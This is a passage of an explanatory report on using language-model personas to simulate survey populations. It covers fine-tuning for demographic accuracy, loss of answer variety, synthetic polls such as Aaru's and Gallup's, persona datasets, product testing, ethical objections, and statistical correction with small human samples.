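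In the study, fine-tuning narrowed the differences in accuracy between groups but widened them on an error measure that also counts how far off each wrong answer is. On average, the gap in this error between the worst and best groups grew from 28 to about 34 percent of the worst group's error. Because the gap is relative, it can grow even when error falls for every group. The table shows two of the groups defined by age and ethnicity, with errors as a share of the answer scale.

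| Group | Error before | Error after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malays aged 55–64 | 0.313 | 0.215 | 31% |
| Chinese aged 25–34 | 0.239 | 0.145 | 39% |

Fine-tuning reduced the error for older Malays slightly more in absolute terms, by 0.098 compared with 0.094, but less as a percentage because their error started higher. After fine-tuning, they had the largest error of any group in this comparison, even though the researchers had balanced the training data between groups.

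The models also learned only each group's most common answer to a question, as if every group were unanimous. The researchers suggest training on the full distribution of responses instead, as Cao and colleagues did for countries.

### Training on the differences between groups

A model can exaggerate the gap between rural and urban people even when it is roughly right about the country as a whole. *ACE-Align* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) trains a model directly on such gaps. It pairs personas that differ in one trait, such as living in a rural or urban area, but share the same country, gender, education and marital status. The training then pushes the difference between the two personas' answers towards the difference between matching people in the World Values Survey.

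For example, suppose that 20 percent of urban people and 40 percent of rural people agree with a statement, but the model gives 10 and 50 percent. The real gap is 20 points and the simulated one is 40, so training shrinks the simulated gap. A model could still get the gap right with the wrong percentages, such as 60 and 80, so the researchers also train it towards each group's most common answer. Combining the two worked best. Training only on the gaps improved the overall score a little, and training only on the most common answers slightly worsened it.

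Llama 3.1 8B received scores from 0 to 100 in 14 countries, where 100 is a perfect match. With one trait in the persona, the average score rose from 81.3 to 85.9. Scores rose from 72.9 to 85.0 for Egypt, from 77.4 to 84.3 for Nigeria and from 74.7 to 79.3 for Ethiopia. The average gap between richer countries and developing or emerging ones fell from 3.40 to 1.11 points on the World Values Survey, and from 2.53 to 0.85 on the International Social Survey Programme, another multi-country survey.

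Scores in the eighties are easy to reach on this scale. In the four-answer example used earlier to compare measures, an equal split between the answers would score 87. *ACE-Align* also wasn't the best method everywhere. For Ethiopia, Cao and colleagues' method scored 83.5 and a standard form of reinforcement learning scored 85.5. On average, *ACE-Align* beat their method by 1.4 points.

The demographic traits that matter differ between countries. For economic values, the largest differences in Australia were between men and women, while in India they were between rural and urban people. Using the same list of traits for every country will probably leave out important divisions in some of them.

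### When helping one group harms another

Training a model on the groups it serves especially badly seems sensible. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tested this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, using 63 personas from China, Slovakia and the United States. The test question was how important God is in the person's life, from 1 to 10. For each of two models, they found the five personas with the worst match and trained the model on those groups' most common answers to non-religious questions.

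The five personas that Bielik, a Polish model, simulated least accurately were all American. Before training, it answered 5 about 90 percent of the time for one group of American men, although 37 percent of the real men answered 10. Training reduced the average error for the five groups by 16.8 percent, which is encouraging because the training included none of their answers about religion.

But the training seems to have raised Bielik's answers for nearly everyone. Its match with Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans, improved by an average of 10.4 percent. In China, where 52 percent of people answered 1, the average error rose by 50.2 percent, and it more than tripled for men over 65 with little education. Bielik's five worst personas were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards.

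The five personas that Qwen3-4B, a smaller Chinese model, simulated least accurately were all in China. Training on these personas increased the model's error on them by an average of 13.9 percent, while it matched Americans more closely than before.

The Chinese personas started with Bielik's smallest error, so even after the increase their average error was no larger than the Americans' had been. The study used only one test question, so it can't show how common such side effects are. But a researcher could easily miss them. Across the 58 groups outside Bielik's training data, the average change was not statistically significant, because the improvement for Slovaks offset much of the damage to the Chinese personas. Anyone who fine-tunes a model for Ghana should therefore retest it on every other country they plan to simulate.

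### Whether fine-tuning keeps disagreement

Evidence conflicts on how fine-tuning affects the variety of answers. Ziaei fine-tuned Tulu 3 on World Values Survey answers and raised its accuracy on new questions from 49.7 to 57.9 percent, but the spread ratio fell from 0.64 to 0.50 and ended at only 0.11 for Nigeria. Always choosing the most common answer to each question overall would be right 52.6 percent of the time, and choosing the most common answer in each country would be right 63.2 percent of the time, though neither method would produce any disagreement within a country. The training moved the model towards choosing each country's most common answer.

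*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports the opposite. After training on enough individual answers from two American surveys and the World Values Survey, four small models gave answers about as varied as people's. The paper measures how often two answers to the same prompt match, then divides the model's rate by the human rate. For example, if people split evenly between two answers, their answers match 50 percent of the time, and if a model splits 90 to 10, its answers match 82 percent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), for a ratio of 1.64. Three of the four models started with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, and all four ended close to 1.

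The type of training probably explains much of the conflict. The four small models were trained to give each answer as often as people do. If 60 of 100 similar people say yes, this training pushes the model toward giving "yes" a probability of 0.6. Ziaei's version of Tulu 3 was instead trained on pairs of answers to prefer one answer in each pair, which can push that answer's probability far above the share of people who give it. When Ziaei trained a smaller model both ways, training on preferences reduced the spread ratio by 0.11, while training on the answers themselves reduced it by only 0.05.

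A model can match the variety in a population's answers and still get its opinions wrong. A model that swapped the 90 percent and the 10 percent would have a perfect spread ratio of 1. Ziaei partly corrected Tulu 3's lack of variety by mixing its answers with those of a model without the survey training. This raised the spread ratio from 0.51 to 0.62 on a separate part of the data, but Nigeria's ratio was still only 0.36.

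### Human data from the people a model is meant to replace

Researchers most want simulations of populations that lack good surveys, but all these methods work best where such surveys already exist. Abels and colleagues could build Ghanaian personas because interviewers had already questioned a national sample of Ghanaians. Czolgowski and Iyasele used Slovaks as a stand-in for Poles because Poland was missing from the latest wave of the World Values Survey. Luo and colleagues tested most countries on a second survey, but it didn't cover Egypt, Ethiopia or Nigeria, so there is no evidence that their improvement in Africa carries over to a different survey.

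Small groups within a country have the same problem. Luo and colleagues trained on groups with as few as 10 respondents, and the Singapore study on groups with as few as 30. When half of a group chooses an answer, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with 10 respondents and 18 with 30, so a model can learn the survey figure perfectly and still be wrong about the group.

This objection is weakest against value personas, because they need only ten answers from each person. Their accuracy improved quickly over the first few personas and then levelled off, so a short survey of a modest sample might be enough to predict answers to many other questions. But the sample would still have to represent the country. A hundred volunteers recruited online in Accra would probably be younger, more urban and better educated than Ghanaians in general, and the personas would reproduce that bias.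 Once interviewers have found a representative sample, asking an eleventh question costs little, so the method is most useful for questions nobody thought to ask at the time.

A statistical model could use the same ten answers. If people in other countries have answered the new question, a researcher could measure how their values predict their answers and apply the result to Ghana. Abels and colleagues compared their personas only with other prompts, so it isn't clear whether a language model would do better than a statistical one. This is worth checking because a lookup table beat four language models at predicting individuals' answers.

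The evidence favours fine-tuning on other countries' answers to the same question when a country has no survey data. The model mostly learns how people in general answer, which provides a reasonable first guess but little information about how the country differs. The prediction will be even weaker if the question is also new. Even a small human sample from the country could help correct the estimate and show how wrong it was.

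## Where are synthetic populations used, and how should they be checked?

Companies and researchers use synthetic populations to estimate public opinion, to produce training data for language models and to test products on simulated users. Each use needs a different kind of accuracy. Opinion estimates have to match the share of real people who hold each view. Training data mostly needs variety and plausible detail. Product tests need personas that behave like real users, including those who get frustrated and quit.

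### Polls without people

Gallup is studying the method with Simile, a company later founded by researchers from the interview study of 1,052 Americans. Starting in autumn 2025, about 1,000 members of Gallup's American panel gave in-depth interviews, which became the basis for personas. In *Gallup Begins Research on Simulated Responses*, Marlar and Ritter write that the personas' answers were close enough to people's to justify more research, particularly on topics the interviews had covered. They give no error figures.

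Gallup will not use simulated answers in its published estimates of opinion. It sees more promise in using them to develop hypotheses and test draft questions before a full survey. Marlar and Ritter also suggest modelling groups that are hard to reach. This use looks less promising, because American tests have found larger errors for small and unusual groups, and Gallup would still have to reach some members of a group to check its personas.

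In March 2026, the news site Axios reported the results of a maternal health survey without disclosing that all the respondents were simulated. The organisation Heartland Forward had commissioned the survey from Aaru, a start-up that simulates populations. According to 50+1, which collects polls, Axios reported that 88 percent of Americans saw maternal mortality as a serious problem and that 43.6 percent knew the American rate was higher than in similar countries. Axios later added an editor's note identifying Aaru as "an AI simulation research firm" (quoted in Tangermann, *Foolish Pollsters Are Now Just Asking AI What Voters Would Say*).

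Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) discloses near the end that Aaru simulates thousands of individuals. But it calls the simulation a poll and presents it as a way to expand on traditional polling, so a reporter could easily misunderstand the method.

Simulations often get this kind of result wrong. A model can probably state correctly how maternal mortality compares between countries, and digital twins tend to answer factual questions correctly even when the people they represent don't. Heartland Forward also reports that support for the proposed policies never fell below two-thirds, even where enthusiasm was lower. In Pew's tests, Smith found that personas made some answers look nearly universal. Heartland Forward's figures may be right, but only a survey of people could confirm them.

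In *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, Weatherby and Recht describe the synthetic findings as made up and argue that polling data has value only "insofar as it summarizes the beliefs and opinions of actual humans". 50+1 does not include synthetic polls in its collection.

Fortune (2026) reports that Aaru simulated the voters in New York's mayoral primary, using data such as card purchases and food-delivery orders, and came within 2,000 votes of the final count. One close forecast is weak evidence without a full list of the company's forecasts. In Verasight's test on 14 Senate races, personas did worse than polling averages. Investors still seem confident in Aaru, which was recently valued at $1 billion, according to Silver Bulletin's *AI polls are fake polls*.

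Political parties can also use simulated focus groups to test messages. In an interview for *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026), Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab describes his team's rules for this. A party should not use simulated voters to learn how people make sense of politics, because a simulation misses the silences and embarrassment of a real conversation. It may use them to help choose a message if the decision is minor and reversible, but not to decide whether to join an alliance. Novelli prefers personas that match a population's statistics to personas invented by a chatbot. He considers digital twins more accurate, but they raise more legal problems because they copy real people.

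Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, worries that politicians will present simulated opinions to voters as what the public really thinks. If voters then adopt those opinions, a later poll could match the simulation partly because the simulation influenced voters.

### Training data

A language model asked for a thousand maths problems tends to repeat itself. The problems vary more if each request asks for one that a particular person, such as a nurse or a beekeeper, might set. PersonaHub, which researchers at Tencent introduced in 2024, contains a billion short personas that models derived from web text. Its mix of people therefore reflects the web rather than any country's population.

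NVIDIA's Nemotron-Personas starts from official statistics. Software samples characteristics such as age, education and occupation in realistic proportions, and a language model writes a description of a person with those characteristics. NVIDIA began with the United States and has since added countries including Japan, India, Singapore and Brazil.

*NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati et al., 2026) describes NVIDIA's open-source tool for building synthetic datasets. The user specifies which columns to draw from statistical distributions and which a model should write, and checks reject bad records. The paper cites research in which rephrased web text made training more efficient when mixed with human writing, but not when used alone.

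A synthetic population can match the census and still describe people unrealistically. A dataset with the right number of Indian farmers could give them all the same cheerful outlook, as invented biographies of Americans tended to do. This could matter a great deal if developers use the personas to teach a model how Indians live, though it hardly matters for generating maths problems.

### Testing products on simulated users

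*MatrAIx* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with 8.3 billion personas, about one for every person alive, for testing AI systems and other software. The personas can fill in questionnaires, talk to chatbots, browse websites and operate apps. Each persona can have up to 1,290 characteristics, such as age and attitude towards risk.

For synthetic personas, software chooses one characteristic at a time. The probability of each value v depends on the characteristics already chosen:

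P(v) ∝ π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

Here π(v) is how common the value is in the whole population, r(v) adjusts for what the software has already chosen, and m(v) is 0 for impossible combinations and 1 for the rest. Suppose 5 percent of people speak English natively, 25 percent speak some and 70 percent speak none. For a North American whose main language is English, r might be 20 for native English and 0.2 for some English. Speaking no English is impossible for this person, so its m is 0. The products are 1.0, 0.05 and 0. Scaled to sum to 100 percent, they give probabilities of about 95, 5 and 0 percent.

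The public version has about a million personas. Of these, 400,000 are synthetic and the rest are based on data about real people. More than half of the personas based on real people come from Wikipedia biographies, and nearly all the others come from data about software developers, Amazon reviewers and American survey respondents. The researchers chose the synthetic personas so that the whole set would roughly match world figures for age, region, gender, and urban or rural residence. Personas from regions that the real data rarely cover must therefore be mostly synthetic, so a company testing an app for rural Ghanaians would probably rely on synthetic ones.

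In 400 trials, personas showed the intended behaviour 91.5 percent of the time. The trials tested ten style traits, such as humour, politeness and how someone comments code. Claude Opus 4.8 both played the personas and judged the results, and no human checked its verdicts. When GPT-5.6 played the personas, the figure was 79 percent.

A company that tests products on synthetic personas could miss problems that only impatient or rambling customers would reveal. None of the five personas told to be impolite in an app did so, and GPT-5.6 never produced a long-winded user. Li, Hao and colleagues say they did not test whether personas withhold information, push back or give up as people do.

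The results also depended heavily on the model. On one product page, the share of personas choosing a paid plan ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 percent across three models given identical personas. Across 88 measures, two models typically agreed about individual personas no more than expected by chance. The researchers recommend repeating important tests with a different model from the one behind the product, because a model may favour its own output. Agreement between two models is still weak evidence about people, since both could make the same mistake.

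### The case for simulation

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. Mistakes do less harm in these studies because a later study with people can catch them. They expect better models to make complete simulated studies possible, including tests of large policy changes that no experiment with people could cover.

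Some of the best evidence for synthetic populations comes from a study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 American experiments. GPT-4 scored 91 percent and laypeople 84 percent on an adjusted measure of the correlation between predicted and real effects. Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt's team did not report separate results for effects that people found hard to predict, where a good simulation would be most useful.

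They also suggest using simulated pilots to estimate the size of an effect, which is risky because even the digital twins with the most information exaggerated experimental effects almost fivefold. Improving a questionnaire is a safer use. Gligorić gives the example of asking simulated respondents how often they eat fruit, how many servings they eat a day, or whether they ate any yesterday. Comparing the answers may reveal an ambiguous question before anyone pays for interviews. Models react to wording and the order of options in ways people may not, so some of the problems they reveal will be false alarms, but these do little harm.

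Anthis and colleagues hope simulation will eventually help researchers in low-income countries who can't afford full studies. But those researchers often study the populations for which personas have had the least testing.

### The case against replacing people

*The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals for replacing human participants with AI, three of them commercial products. Fourteen cited speed or scale as a benefit, eight cited lower costs or less labour, eight cited more diverse data, and six cited protecting participants from harm.

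Agnew and colleagues concede that better technology may solve the practical problems, such as invented facts, missing minority views and outdated attitudes. Harvard's Ash Center suggests that personas could stay up to date by reading the news before they answer, but Verasight's personas became less varied when they did this.

The main objection of Agnew and colleagues would apply even to an accurate simulation. Replacing participants with personas gives researchers and developers more power over the people they study, because personas can't withhold their data, drop out, complain or report abuse as participants can. A persona of a Dalit woman might correctly predict what most Dalit women think about job quotas, but it can't refuse consent or tell the researchers they are asking the wrong question, and no Dalit woman chose it to speak for her.

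They also argue that researchers understand an answer partly by imagining themselves in the other person's place. If an alien in a laboratory clicked on one of two website designs, researchers couldn't tell whether it preferred that design. The comparison is imperfect because language models learn from human writing, but a persona's rating of a website still doesn't come from a person using it.

Anthis and colleagues reply that theoretical arguments can settle only so much and that researchers should test simulations. This answers doubts about accuracy well, but not the objection about consent and power. A stronger reply to that objection is that many surveys already give people little influence. Respondents choose from fixed answers and may never see the results, so they lose much less when a simulation replaces a survey about shampoo than when it replaces a public consultation on housing.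 Simulation could also spare people distressing questions, and Agnew and colleagues accept that the practical problems don't weaken that argument.

They suggest asking the people concerned whether they want a simulation to take their place and, if so, letting them supervise it. The MatrAIx researchers agree that testing a product on personas does not remove the duty to consult the people it affects.

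### Correcting a simulation with a small human sample

Suppose 62 percent of 10,000 personas support a policy. Researchers then ask 100 randomly chosen people the same question and create a persona for each of them in the same way. If 51 percent of the people support the policy but 60 percent of their personas do, the personas overestimate support by 9 points. Subtracting those 9 points from the original 62 percent gives a corrected estimate of 53 percent.

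The general formula lets researchers decide how much to rely on the personas:

estimate = λ × (average of all personas) + (average of people − λ × average of their personas)

With λ = 1, the estimate is 62 + (51 − 60) = 53 percent. With λ = 0, the estimate leaves out the personas and equals the people's own 51 percent.

The correction can remove a consistent error, but the result still has the uncertainty of a small sample. Its variance is

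λ² Var(ŷ) / N + Var(y − λŷ) / n

Here, y is a person's answer, ŷ is the persona's answer, N is the number of personas in the large simulation, and n is the number of people. With 10,000 personas, the first part is tiny. The second depends on how well each persona matches the person it represents. The table shows the margin of error in the example when λ = 1.

| Method | Margin of error |
|---|---|
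| 100 people, no personas | 9.8 points |
| Personas that match 90% of the people | 6.0 points |
| Personas that match 80% | 8.6 points |
| Personas that match 65% | 11.5 points |
| Personas that match 50%, about what chance would give | 13.8 points |

The researchers would do better to ignore the personas if they match fewer than about three-quarters of the people, so individual accuracy matters even when the aim is only a national total.

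Choosing the λ that makes the estimate most precise largely avoids this problem. With a very large number of personas, n people then give about as precise an estimate as n / (1 − ρ²) people would without personas, where ρ is the correlation between people's answers and their personas' answers. At a correlation of 0.2, close to what Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 100 people give the precision of about 104. At 0.5, they give the precision of about 133.

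Krsteski, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data*, tested the correction with 100 people on three American survey questions about diet, living standards and the Supreme Court. Before correction, the average errors of four simulation methods ranged from 35 to 86 percent of the true value. With λ = 1, the average errors fell to 7 to 19 percent, but the estimates were less precise than those from the 100 people alone. With λ chosen from the data, the average errors were below 5.5 percent. With this λ, the personas added as much precision as 1 to 7 extra people would have on average, and 14 in the best case.

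The average λ for each question was between 0.05 and 0.3, so the corrected estimates came mostly from people's answers. With a λ of 0.05, the estimate in the example would be 51.1 percent. The models were small or are now old, and better ones might contribute more.

The correction assumes that the 100 people represent the population and that researchers made these people's personas in the same way as the other 10,000. The people's answers must also be new to the system, so the same answers can't be used for both fine-tuning and correction. With 1,000 human answers, Krsteski and colleagues got the smallest error by using 20 percent to fine-tune the model and the rest for correction.

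A national correction can also make the estimate for a group worse. If a population is half rural and half urban, and personas overestimate rural support by 18 points but get urban support right, subtracting the average error of 9 points from both groups leaves the rural estimate 9 points too high and makes the urban estimate 9 points too low. In the diet survey, correction reduced the error for six of seven groups but raised it for women from 4.6 to 7.3 percent.

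Local respondents are necessary because the 9-point error is specific to one model, one question and one population. Personas of Ghanaians might underestimate support for the same policy, so answers from Americans can't correct them. Krsteski and colleagues worked only in English and in the United States, so their results don't show how much personas would add to a Ghanaian survey.

### What to report and what to check

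Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Whose Personae?*, reviewed 63 persona studies from leading AI conferences. Only 35 percent discussed whether their personas were representative, and 43 percent aimed at an unspecified general population. The review left out preprints and much of social science, so practice there may differ. Batzner and colleagues recommend that researchers:

- define the task the personas are for
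- name the population they represent
- document where the data came from and which parts a model wrote
- discuss whether the personas and the setting resemble real life
- publish all the personas and the code
- disclose their funding and how their own backgrounds may have shaped the work.

Researchers should also report the exact model, prompt and settings. Tangermann cites work by the psychologist Jamie Cummins in which a few of these choices dramatically changed how well simulated answers matched human ones. Gallup also says never to describe simulated results in language that implies people answered, a rule that would have helped Axios's readers.

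None of the six recommendations requires comparing the personas' answers with those of real people. *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants* (2024) does call for such a comparison, and it is essential in a country where nobody has tested the personas. A team starting work in a new country should:

- Decide what the result is for and how large an error would change the decision.
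- Survey a random sample of local people in the languages they speak. A hundred people give a margin of error of about 10 points for the country, and each important group needs its own sample. A team that can't afford this can still use personas to draft questions, but it shouldn't publish percentages.
- Test several subjects, including trust in institutions as well as religion.
- Compare the spread of answers and the differences between groups as well as the totals.
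- Repeat the simulation with another country's name, which should make the match worse.
- Run the same personas on a second model.
- Ask local people to review the questions, the personas and the planned use.
- Repeat the human survey as time passes or the topic changes. Gallup plans to measure how quickly accuracy declines in both cases.
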